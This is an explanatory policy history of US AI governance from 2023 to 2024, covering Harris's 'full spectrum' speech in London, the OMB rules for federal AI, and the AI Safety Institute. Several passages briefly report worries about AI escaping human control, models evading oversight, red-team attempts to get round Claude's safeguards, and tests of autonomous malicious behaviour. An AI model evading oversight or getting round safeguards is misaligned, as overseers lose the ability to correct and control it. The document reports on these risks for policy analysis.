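Harris spoke for 15 minutes to about 250 guests, including the former prime minister Theresa May. These details come from *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023), the notes that one travelling journalist shared with the rest of the press.

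Harris first acknowledged that some threats from AI could affect everyone. She named cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and "AI-formulated bio-weapons that could endanger the lives of millions", according to the official transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She said people often call these threats existential because they could endanger humanity's existence. She described them as profound and called for global action.

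She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and "which, to many people, also feel existential". She gave four cases and ended each with a question:

- A faulty algorithm removes an older man from his health plan. Is that not existential for him?
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs. Is that not existential for her?
- Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison for something he did not do. Is that not existential for his family?
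- AI-generated falsehoods leave people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction. Is that not existential for democracy?

Harris used these cases to support a definition of AI safety that covers "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people. By this definition, AI would be truly safe only if governments managed all of these dangers.

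Civil-rights groups already knew of cases like the first three. OSTP had described a disabled client who lost home care because of an algorithm, and lawmakers had written to Biden about false facial-recognition matches. The White House had also given reporters similar examples before Harris's July meeting with civil-society leaders, in a briefing archived by the American Presidency Project. In London, Harris added the claim that such harms could also be existential.

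Harris's description of the extreme threats left out loss of control. The cyberattacks and bioweapons she mentioned would need someone to use them, whereas Sunak had spoken of an AI system that people could no longer stop. She therefore accepted only the part of the case for existential risk that fit most easily into national security policy. A bioweapon that killed millions would be a catastrophic risk, but not an existential one unless it also threatened humanity's survival.

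The executive order had addressed loss of control in a clause about models that evade human oversight. On the day of the speech, the United States also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by 28 countries and the European Union. The declaration, as reproduced in *On the UK Summit* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The government had therefore not ruled the subject out, and omitting it was a choice about this speech.

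Harris did discuss loss of control four weeks later, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed her at the New York Times DealBook Summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President in a Moderated Conversation* (Harris, 2023), she called existential risks "real" and brought up the *Terminator* films, in which machines fight people. She told Sorkin that many would argue this possibility should be taken seriously, but said, "It is not a current threat."

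### Where "existential to whom" comes from

About half an hour before Harris spoke in London, her office sent reporters a background note. In the copy that Bilbassy-Charters circulated, an unnamed White House official wrote that Harris "has often asked: existential to whom?" The official explained that the catastrophic risks in the headlines were existential to humanity, while harms that people were already suffering could feel existential to them. The question summarizes the speech fairly, but Harris did not ask it there.

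If the official was right, Harris had been using the phrase for some time, though the note gives no earlier date or place. She paraphrased it at Bletchley on 2 November, telling reporters that existential threats should be defined partly by "who they may harm" (*Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley*, Harris, 2023). She used the exact words in public at the DealBook Summit on 29 November. By then she had changed her example of the older person, who was now giving away life savings to a scammer who had cloned a grandson's voice.

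The note listed three aims for the speech: to define AI safety and urge other countries to address every kind of risk, to describe a future in which AI served the public interest, and to present American measures as a model for the world. The official grouped "existential to whom?" with other questions about who gains and who loses from AI, such as "Whose interests are being served?" and "Who has been at the table?" Harris believed that earlier technological changes had left behind workers, women, communities of colour and people outside the richest countries.

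### Testing the argument

Critics object that Harris changed the meaning of a word. Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* describes her as broadening "existential" beyond human extinction, without condemning her for it. The objection is easier to see with the argument written out:

1. Governments must act on existential threats.
2. Losing his health plan is existential for the older man.
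3. Therefore governments must act on the algorithm that took it away.

If "existential" means the end of humanity in the first line and the ruin of one life in the second, the third line does not follow, a mistake philosophers call equivocation. The wider meaning also makes the word less useful. A house fire or a bankruptcy can feel existential to the person who suffers it, so an official who wanted to discuss threats to all of humanity would need another term.

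The crudest version of this criticism does not apply to Harris, who plainly did not think that a wrongful arrest could end civilisation. She said that present harms "feel" existential, and she listed threats to humanity as a whole separately in her definition. But she did use the word to make present harms sound more serious, and with her four questions she invited the audience to put very different losses in one class.

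Her defenders can reply that she was making a claim about whose losses count and what a government should act on. The questions in the background note support this reading. It also fits a complaint that Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had made in October. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* quotes her argument that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts resources and "legislative attention".

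On this reading, the argument holds without the word "existential." The older man has lost something serious, his government can do something about it, and it still has a duty to him even if a larger danger exists. That is enough to reject an "overriding focus" on catastrophe, the position the White House had told reporters Harris would oppose.

Asking "existential to whom?" is not enough to show how much effort each danger deserves. Someone worried about extinction can ask the same question and answer "all of us", since extinction would be existential for the older man, the woman, the father and everyone else. Permanence also matters, because a court can free the father and an insurer can restore the health plan, but extinction cannot be reversed.

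Probability could outweigh both points, and Harris did not discuss it. Suppose an official thinks there is one chance in 100,000 that AI will kill all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is:

8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 deaths

That would justify a large budget. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected loss falls to eight deaths, and the case for spending the money on addressing wrongful arrests looks much stronger. (Also counting the future generations that extinction would prevent gives far larger numbers.) Nobody has a reliable way to choose between the two probabilities, and asking whose losses count does not help.

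In her fourth case, unlike the first three, "existential" has something close to its usual meaning, because democracy is an institution that could cease to exist. But the evidence for this case was weaker. When a reporter at Bletchley asked about the coming elections, Harris pointed to Russian interference in the American election of 2016, which took place before generative AI was in common use. She argued, plausibly, that AI would make false information harder to recognise, but she was predicting harm to democracy, not describing harm that had already happened.

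At the DealBook Summit, Harris relied more on timing, contrasting the *Terminator* scenario with "current threats". This is a separate argument, and it works only if governments can safely wait to address the later danger, because people's losses ten years from now may matter as much as losses today. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI division DeepMind, thought governments could not wait. He told ITPro Today that nobody should wait "till the eve of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to discuss its risks.

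Angus Colwell attacked Harris's examples in *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI*, an article in the Spectator, a conservative British magazine. He pointed out that people already remove patients from health plans by accident and imprison the innocent, and that AI is supposed to compensate for human error. He was right that an algorithm might make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaces, but somebody has to measure whether it does, as the civil-rights groups had been asking. A faulty program can also repeat one mistake across a whole state before anyone notices.

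### What Harris announced

The most important announcement was the AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST whose remit covered both kinds of risk. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023), the institute would write guidelines for evaluating and reducing "dangerous capabilities" and produce technical guidance for regulators on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content.

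Sunak had promised something similar for Britain's own institute, saying in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* that it would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. The two institutes' stated remits therefore differed much less than the two leaders' speeches.

Harris also announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest. They were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Heising-Simons, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, the Democracy Fund, the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They planned to coordinate their grants around five aims:

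- protecting democracy and rights
- encouraging innovation in the public interest
- helping workers through the changes that AI brings
- making AI more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules

None of these aims explicitly concerns extinction or weapons, although international rules might cover both. The $200 million pledge mainly supported Harris's side of the argument about priorities and was larger than the Open Philanthropy grants to RAND and Georgetown that Politico had reported in October. The comparison is rough because the fact sheet doesn't give the period the pledge covered, each foundation's share or how much of the money was new. Harris's office called the pledge "unprecedented" in *ICYMI*, a White House press release about the speech.

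Most of the remaining announcements were about present harms or the conduct of governments. OMB published draft rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The White House planned a virtual hackathon to build tools that detect and block scam calls made with cloned voices, and called for international standards for identifying AI-generated content. The State Department would work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries, on a pledge to respect rights when governments buy and use AI.

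Thirty countries had also joined an American declaration on the military use of AI. It committed them to legal reviews, testing and compliance with the laws of war. No new measure in the fact sheet dealt specifically with bioweapons or major cyberattacks, the two extreme threats Harris had named. The executive order had covered both threats two days earlier, so their absence from the new measures is weak evidence that she was neglecting them.

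### Harris at Bletchley Park

Harris attended two sessions at the summit on 2 November, one with other leaders and another that included company executives and civil-society representatives. Journalists could not stay for the discussions, so most of what is known about her part comes from her staff. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023* (Green, 2023) includes a White House official's description of what she planned to tell each session.

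The official described the "full spectrum" for the first session as threats to "individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy". The description omitted threats to humanity as a whole, which had come first in the speech, though an aide may simply have been shortening the list. In the second session, Harris planned to tell companies to put the wellbeing of customers, the security of communities and the stability of democracies ahead of profit.

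As Harris arrived, a reporter shouted a question about whether the summit would make a difference, and she said it would. She did not answer a second question, about whether AI would "exterminate us". Politicians often ignore shouted questions, so her silence reveals little about her views.

Harris told reporters afterwards that part of the American role had been "to require" some appreciation of the full spectrum of risks, and that she had wanted civil society to have an equal voice. Her office had already helped get civil-society leaders invited, according to an anonymous source cited in ITPro Today. Deborah Raji, Alondra Nelson and Alexandra Reeve Givens were among those expected to attend. But Michael Frank noted in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil-society organisations in town gathered at the British Library because they were not on the guest list.

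The summit was also broader than its reputation. Frank, who worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, divides the summit's discussions into four subjects: misuse of AI, unexpected abilities in new models, "rogue AI", and effects on society such as bias and unemployment. He quotes the participants' conclusion that current systems "do not present an existential risk", which was close to what Harris told Sorkin later that month. In the declaration, the governments called fairness, privacy, reducing bias and several other issues "critically important".

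### How people received the speech

British complaints were mostly about timing. MacAskill and Coulter (2023), in *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum'*, reported that some British executives and lawmakers thought Washington was trying to overshadow Sunak. Harris had also invited research groups to a private event at the US embassy, and they might have to leave Bletchley early to attend. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the London company Builder.ai, said this "undermines the core focus here". A source in Britain's technology department did not mind the American announcements but "would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

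Anand Menon, who directed the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) that the United States "definitely cut across the summit". A British official replied that Washington had disclosed its plan for an institute months earlier, and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit. Sunak told Harris at Downing Street that her speech was "incredibly significant", which did not necessarily mean he agreed with it. A source in his office was "v pleased" to have so many important visitors talking about AI, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’* (2023).

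Politico's reporters called the speech "a gentle rebuke" to a summit focused on existential risk. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that had led a coalition thanking Harris for highlighting present harms, reprinted their article in *FLASHBACK* (2024) to support her run for president. Matt Clifford, Sunak's lead official on the summit, told Politico that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". He argued that companies were already training models that were in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones, so their dangers were near-term too.

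Colwell was much harsher, and thought Harris had fallen back on the language she knew best. "Not everything is about civil rights," he wrote, when badly programmed technology might kill everyone. He predicted two political camps. Elon Musk and others on the technology-minded right would fear extinction, while Harris and Meta's Nick Clegg would treat that fear as a distraction from the real problem of bias. "Kamala has picked hers," he concluded. This overlooked Harris's own conclusion, which asked governments to address both.

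Frank was more sympathetic. He heard a diplomatic version of an argument many critics of the summit were making, that focusing on the most advanced models would undermine work on bias, discrimination and automated decisions. Some of those critics believed that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety.

American conservatives focused on other passages. The Washington Examiner reported that the Republican National Committee shared a clip of Harris talking about disinformation and climate change. NewsBusters' *Harris Calls for AI Censorship* (2023) treated her remarks on disinformation as a call to suppress speech. In the address, she called for new laws on AI safety and privacy but did not propose banning any kind of speech.

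The AI newsletter Transformer, which wanted action on extreme risks, found the speech encouraging. Its article *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, written when she became the likely Democratic nominee in July 2024, cites her remark about "the very existence of humanity" as evidence that she took the danger seriously. That reading is generous, because she was speaking in London during a summit about extreme risks and could hardly have left them out, and she spent much longer on present harms. Her answer at the DealBook Summit is slightly better evidence, because Sorkin had asked only about regulation and she raised existential risk herself.

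Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction, was more disappointed with the summit's official statements, because the declaration went no further than "catastrophic" harm and Sunak avoided the subject of existential risk in his closing speech. But he held a view Harris could have agreed with, that attention to one kind of danger need not come at the expense of the other. In *On the UK Summit*, he called the supposed trade-off "itself a distraction from doing good things".

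### A split with the President's staff?

Officials told Politico that the emphasis on present harms was intentional. Harris's aides said she wanted every country, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. "You're picking up what we're putting down," one official said. Her staff evidently liked the interpretation in the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris", which her office included in its list of coverage to read.

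Any contrast intended was with Sunak, not with anyone in Washington. The official who wrote the background note presented the speech as American policy, including the view that catastrophic risks were profound and needed global action. Harris repeatedly attributed her positions to "President Biden and I". Several officials told Politico that she had pressed colleagues since June for a timetable for the executive order because she wanted a finished order to take abroad. The order she took to London required companies to report on dangerous models.

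Harris and Biden differed in emphasis, as their speeches at the signing had shown. They could have divided the subject without disagreeing, since Harris, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, had worked on fraud and privacy for years. A vice president is unlikely to give a major speech abroad that the president's staff oppose, so the text would probably be much the same even if there had been an argument over it. The official who complained of "many voices" demanding an overriding focus on catastrophe did not name them, and none of the reports from London places them inside the White House.

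## November 2023 to 2024: the rules for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

The measures Harris announced in London included draft rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB (2023) published the 26-page draft the same day and accepted comments until 5 December. Young signed the final memorandum on 28 March 2024. From 1 December 2024, its central rule required agencies to follow certain minimum practices whenever they used AI that significantly affected people's rights or safety, or stop using it.

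The OMB memorandum's requirements were close to what civil-rights groups had demanded in August 2023, when they asked for proof that a system worked before the government used it. The memorandum also turned much of the AI Bill of Rights into binding instructions. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the two texts and finds the same categories of affected rights and services, and some identical phrases about testing. Sorelle Friedler helped write the AI Bill of Rights and contributed to the memorandum, so she is not a neutral source on either, but anyone can check the matching wording.

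OMB told agencies which effects they had to guard against, rather than relying more on NIST's risk framework, which lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. Data privacy got the least attention of OSTP's five principles. According to Friedler and Selbst, some officials believed the Privacy Act of 1974 was already sufficient.

### The two categories

AI is rights-impacting if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that concerns a specific person or organisation and has a legal, material or similarly significant effect. The effect may be on civil rights, liberties or privacy, on equal opportunity in areas such as housing and work, or on access to important government services.

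AI is safety-impacting if its output produces an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets such as classified information.

Young also listed 14 purposes under each heading that agencies had to presume belonged there. These are some of them:

| Presumed rights-impacting | Presumed safety-impacting |
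|---|---|
| Identifying criminal suspects, including by facial recognition | Controlling the safety-critical functions of dams, power grids or nuclear reactors |
| Deciding someone's asylum or detention status | Driving a vehicle |
| Screening tenants or job applicants | Moving a robot in a workplace or hospital |
| Detecting fraud against government services | Controlling the design or transport of hazardous chemicals or biological agents |
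| Recommending who should have custody of a child | Choosing whether to summon first responders |

Medical diagnosis is on both lists. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. This officer could decide that a particular system did not meet the definition, but needed a written risk assessment to do so and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

The memorandum counts even the simplest system as AI if it does more than follow rules that people have written. It covers the Department of Veterans Affairs' use of logistic regression, an old statistical method that fits weights to past cases, to score patients' health risks. A points system whose weights an official chose by hand is not covered. OSTP's principles had covered both, which was the point of Venkatasubramanian's remark about the Excel spreadsheet.

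### The minimum practices

For either kind of AI, an agency had to:

- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, benefits, risks and data
- test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use
- have someone who was not directly involved in developing it review the evidence
- monitor it for declining performance and new effects on rights or safety
- have people review its risks at least once a year
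- reduce new risks as they emerged
- train the staff who operated it, including not to trust its output too readily
- identify decisions the AI must not make without additional human oversight
- publish a plain-language description, and give reasonable notice to people who dealt with the system and were likely to feel its effects

For rights-impacting AI, the agency also had to:

- look for discrimination and reduce it
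- consult the communities affected
- keep checking for discrimination while the system was in use
- notify people when the AI led to a decision against them
- let them appeal to a human, where practicable
- let them opt out in favour of a human, where practicable

### From the draft to the final text

OMB received 208 written submissions and answered them in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Civil-rights groups mostly wanted to protect provisions already in the draft. The Leadership Conference (2023) and its co-signatories listed parts of the draft that "should not be diluted", and the ACLU (2023) praised many provisions while recommending ways to strengthen them.

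They worried most about waivers. A chief AI officer could excuse a system from one or more practices if following them would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An official under pressure to keep a system running could read the second ground broadly. The Leadership Conference wanted waivers to expire, to be open to appeal, and to be reported publicly. OMB agreed to public summaries and required officers to certify each year that their waivers were still valid, but it added no expiry date or appeals process.

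The final text was stricter than the draft in some places and looser in others.

| Subject | Draft, November 2023 | Final, March 2024 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance date | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 | Looser |
| Role of the AI in a rights-impacting decision | "A basis" | "A principal basis" | Looser |
| Extensions | For a "limited and defined duration" | One year at most, with no renewal | Stricter |
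| Waivers | Report to OMB | Also certify each year and publish a summary | Stricter |
| Proof from real-world tests | "To the extent practicable" | No such qualification | Stricter |
| Human appeal | Required, unless law or government-wide guidance ruled it out | Required "where practicable" | Looser |
| Opting out | No exception for fraud detection | Not required for AI used solely against fraud or cyberattacks, or in criminal investigations | Looser |
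| Biometric identification | Facial and iris matching by police | Also picking people out of a crowd in public places | Stricter |

The added word "principal" may matter most. Suppose a caseworker reads an applicant's file and also sees a risk score. Under the draft, the score would count if it was one basis for the decision. Under the final text, the agency could argue that the file was the principal basis and that the score only informed the decision. OMB explained that some commenters feared the draft definitions would cover innocuous uses. That concern was reasonable, but people often defer to a computer's recommendation even when they are free to reject it, a tendency Young's memorandum defined as "automation bias".

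OMB refused several larger requests. Some commenters wanted it to ban predictive policing and emotion recognition, but it classified them as rights-impacting instead because it preferred to let agencies use AI wherever the benefits outweighed manageable risks. It declined to make agencies' budgets depend on compliance. It also left out federal grants, although the Center for Democracy and Technology (2023) had wanted chief AI officers to be responsible for grants that pay for AI.

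The rules covered federal police, unlike the AI Bill of Rights, which had a wide exemption for law enforcement. The intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices, and national security systems were exempt altogether, as Biden's order required. Some commenters shared Faiza Patel's worry about loopholes and feared that agencies would use the national security exemption to shield policing and immigration tools. OMB replied that federal law limits which systems qualify.

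### A fraud model, step by step

Fraud detection is on the rights-impacting list. A federal agency that wants a model to flag disability benefit claims for fraud must therefore follow all 15 practices, unless its chief AI officer removes the system from the category or grants a waiver.

The agency starts with the impact assessment, which has to state the expected benefit, preferably in numbers such as money saved, and show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives. The assessment also has to document where the data came from and whether they represent the people who will make claims. Past fraud cases can carry the same bias as the arrest records in OSTP's policing example.

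Next come tests in realistic conditions. Imagine a million claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. The model catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

10,000 × 0.80 = 8,000 fraudulent claims flagged

990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800 honest claims flagged

About 71% of the people the model flags are honest. This may be tolerable if a flag leads only to a phone call, but much less so if it stops a payment. The agency should not use the model unless the tests show that it will deliver its benefits and that the agency has sufficiently reduced the risks. Someone outside the development team then has to review the results, but may work for the same agency.

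The agency also has to compare the model's errors across demographic groups. Suppose one group makes a fifth of the honest claims, and the model wrongly flags 4% of them, compared with 1.5% of everyone else's. That group then receives 7,920 of the 19,800 false flags, or 40%. The agency has to check whether the model is using something like a postal code as a proxy for race, and reduce disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Young did not set a numerical limit for these disparities. Upturn had proposed a search for a less discriminatory model, which would be one way to reduce the gap, but Young did not require one.

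The agency may not have the data to make this comparison. Commenters disagreed about whether agencies should collect more information on race and other protected traits. The same tension between testing and privacy had recurred in the letters of August 2023. OMB settled on steps that agencies could take with data they already had, which might not include race.

The agency also consults people before launch. It doesn't have to ask suspected fraudsters for their views, but it should consider when to consult civil-society groups or academics. It has to describe the model in its public inventory of AI uses and give claimants reasonable notice that it uses AI.

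If the model flags an honest claimant and the agency stops her payments, the agency must notify her that its use of AI led to the decision, tell her how to contact it and, where applicable, explain her right to appeal. It may delay the notice during an active criminal investigation. It must explain the decision itself only if another law or policy requires it to. A human must reconsider her case where practicable, and the agency can use its existing appeals process to do so. OMB added an exception after the draft, so she cannot opt out of the model if the agency uses it solely to fight fraud.

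The Leadership Conference argued that notice and remedies like these fell below the constitutional minimum for decisions about public benefits. OMB answered that the practices supplemented existing law, so the claimant would keep any stronger constitutional rights she already had.

The agency has to keep monitoring the model and review it at least once a year, with new tests. It must stop using the model in any of these situations:

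- it has not carried out the required practices by 1 December 2024 and has no extension or waiver
- it cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination
- the risks to rights or safety exceed an acceptable level and it cannot reduce them enough

The last of these depends on what the agency itself considers acceptable. All of these rules apply only to federal agencies. The Leadership Conference pointed out that state and local governments make most benefits decisions. The memorandum would not have covered the state algorithm that took home care away from the disabled client OSTP described.

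### What "safety" means here

Suppose another agency wants AI to open and close the gates of a dam. This use is presumed to be safety-impacting, so the first nine practices apply. The agency might test the system against floods and broken sensors, and it would have to assess the danger to people living downstream. If the gates have to move too quickly for a person to approve each decision, the system needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of serious harm. The agency does not have to offer the six additional protections for rights, such as the chance to opt out, because the system makes no decision about a particular person.

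The memorandum mainly addresses the danger that a deployed system does its job badly, which in the case of a dam could kill a great many people. It hardly deals with the dangerous abilities of advanced models or with loss of control. A small program that controls a dam triggers all nine practices, but the most capable chatbot in the world triggers none if an agency uses it only to summarise news articles, even if it could also help someone make a weapon.

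There is some overlap. An agency that used AI to control the design of hazardous biological agents would have to follow the safety practices. Young also encouraged but did not require agencies buying generative AI, particularly dual-use foundation models, to ask for red-teaming results. But her examples of what to test for were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe and deceptive outputs. She excluded work on general methods for testing AI, which was among the new AI Safety Institute's tasks.

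A summary of the draft on GovForum describes the memorandum's purpose as focusing attention on "concrete harms", and the final text fits that description. The word "safety" in this memorandum is not a sign of concern about extinction.

### What agencies had done by the end of 2024

Agencies were fairly quick to set up the required offices and plans. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found from public information that, by 20 October 2024, 86% of 35 large agencies had published a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the rules. Only 12% of the agencies covered by an earlier order on AI had published the plans that order required.

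The new chief AI officers had little money or time for the job. Of those whom agencies had publicly named, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer. About 65% of agencies had not specifically requested funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Agencies that requested money to run the chief AI officer's office asked for an average of $270,000, excluding the Defense Department, which asked for far more. That average might pay for one or two specialists to help oversee all the listed practices.

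Agencies differed in how they divided the work of classifying systems. OPM (2024), the government's personnel office, planned to have three staff members from its legal, privacy and diversity offices analyse each proposed use and make a recommendation to the chief AI officer.

By mid-December 2024, 37 agencies had reported 1,757 uses of AI, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024). They classed 227 of these, or 13%, as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. FedScoop (2024) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 145 of the 227. This is probably largely because the department runs a large hospital system, and medical uses are on both the rights-impacting and safety-impacting lists. By 23 January 2025, later submissions had raised the total to 2,133 uses, 351 of them in the two categories, according to OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case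 Inventory* (2025).

The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, a summary of the December inventory, reports that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. But MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 uses had received extensions of up to a year. These figures are compatible because a system that lacked one required practice still needed an extension or a waiver. Independent evaluation was among the practices that agencies most often asked to delay.

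Only 21 of the 227 uses, about 9%, had no extension. The others could continue while agencies finished the missing work, with temporary measures to limit the risks. These figures don't include how many systems agencies shut down because of the rule, so they can't show whether the threat to stop non-compliant AI changed much in practice. The longest extensions were due to end on 1 December 2025, more than ten months after Biden left office and about eight months after the Trump administration replaced the memorandum.

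## 2024: the AI Safety Institute and the National Security Memorandum

The OMB memorandum left general methods for testing AI to the AI Safety Institute, and the rules for AI in national security systems to a separate presidential memorandum. In 2024, national security staff and specialists in advanced models took up this work and concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and systems that act on their own. They still listed discrimination as a concern, but they set fewer tests and deadlines for it, and the people it might affect had fewer ways to find out about it.

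### The AI Safety Institute's money, staff and tests

The institute started with a small budget. Senator Chuck Schumer announced in March 2024 that NIST would receive up to $10 million to set it up, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. That was a little more than OSTP's 2023 budget and less than Open Philanthropy granted RAND in spring 2023.

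When Harris announced the institute in London, its remit covered both dangerous capabilities and technical guidance on discrimination. In an interview cited in CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, its director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a narrower focus on advanced AI, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Few of the harms described in the AI Bill of Rights came from such models.

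In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Axios reported in *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) that he would design and run tests for national security risks in the most advanced models. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started a project to have outsiders evaluate advanced models. Raimondo's other appointments included Adam Russell as chief vision officer, Mara Campbell as chief of staff and Rob Reich as senior adviser, according to a copy of the announcement posted by Phib, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024).

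Companies took part in the institute's tests voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December. They measured the models' performance on biological, cyber and software-development tasks and tried to get round Claude's safeguards, but reported no measurements of bias.

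The institute's first guidance for developers, a draft from July 2024, dealt with the deliberate misuse of AI for biological weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented. Such images were already doing harm, so the institute was working on present harms as well as future catastrophes. But the draft had no method for testing whether a model treats one group of people worse than another. NIST advised developers on bias in a separate guide to generative AI, as one of 12 risks, but the institute's published test results did not cover it.

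### Objections to Christiano and to a grant for RAND

A month before Christiano's appointment, two anonymous sources told VentureBeat that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said managers had rushed the hiring through and that most staff had learned of it only that day.

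Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended Christiano's appointment. He told VentureBeat that Biden's executive order had given NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". But he understood why scientists at a measurement agency were uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it drove out NIST's best scientists.

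She went ahead with Christiano's appointment. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* quotes the official defence, which was that the institute needed "the top talent our nation has to offer" and had chosen people who were the best in their fields. This defended Christiano's competence, which nobody had questioned, but did not address the worry about his priorities.

The VentureBeat article is the clearest report of a dispute inside the government over existential risk. The dispute concerned one appointment at NIST, not White House policy, and the article relied on two unnamed sources. Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano had not replied when it was published.

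In December 2023, lawmakers from both parties on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about research grants it was planning, including a possible grant to RAND, a potential partner of the institute. They complained that NIST had not been transparent or announced a competition for the money. Politico had reported on RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy two months earlier, but the lawmakers' complaint was about procedure. It would have been just as valid if NIST had planned to pay a civil-rights group without a competition.

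Civil-rights advocates defended the institute when it faced cuts in February 2025. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that closing it would undermine efforts to make AI tools safe and effective. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which worked on catastrophic risk, also objected to the cuts.

### The tests Biden ordered

Biden issued the National Security Memorandum on 24 October 2024. National Security Council staff had prepared it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, and its classified annex mainly concerned threats from adversaries. An official called the memorandum "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute" in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024).

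The public text of Biden's (2024) *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* does not contain the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "extinction". It defines AI safety broadly, as reducing harm to individuals and society from misuse, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. This definition is close to the one Harris had given in London, but the memorandum's instructions to the testers are more selective.

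| Risk | Who would test | What Biden ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | AI Safety Institute; National Security Agency for classified tests | The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid tests of whether models could speed up attacks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute; Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help plan classified tests | A plan for classified tests within 210 days, and a pilot project at the Department of Energy within 270 |
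| Nuclear and radiological threats | Department of Energy | Seek to develop rapid tests within 120 days, and complete first evaluations of a frontier model within 180 |
| Autonomy | AI Safety Institute | Test whether models can carry out malicious behaviour on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models |
| Discrimination, privacy and free expression | AI Safety Institute | Address these risks in voluntary tests "as appropriate", with no date |

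Biden also gave the institute 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests had to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomy. The institute could add other risks, but the tests were meant to find abilities that might threaten national security, and bias was not one of the required subjects. The executive order had also left bias out of the test results that companies initially had to report.

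Only one of the institute's tasks on social harms had a deadline. Within 180 days, it had to issue guidance to developers on societal risks, "such as the misuse of models to harass or impersonate individuals". Both examples involve deliberate harm, but a hiring model can mark down women's résumés without anyone intending it. A developer could follow advice on harassment without ever checking for that kind of fault.

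The memorandum went further on autonomy than the executive order, which had covered self-replication. Biden asked the institute to check whether a model could automate the making of other dangerous models, an ability closer to the self-improvement step in the argument about loss of control. He did not endorse that argument, which depends on models having this ability, and a person who thought extinction very unlikely could still want to know whether they have it.

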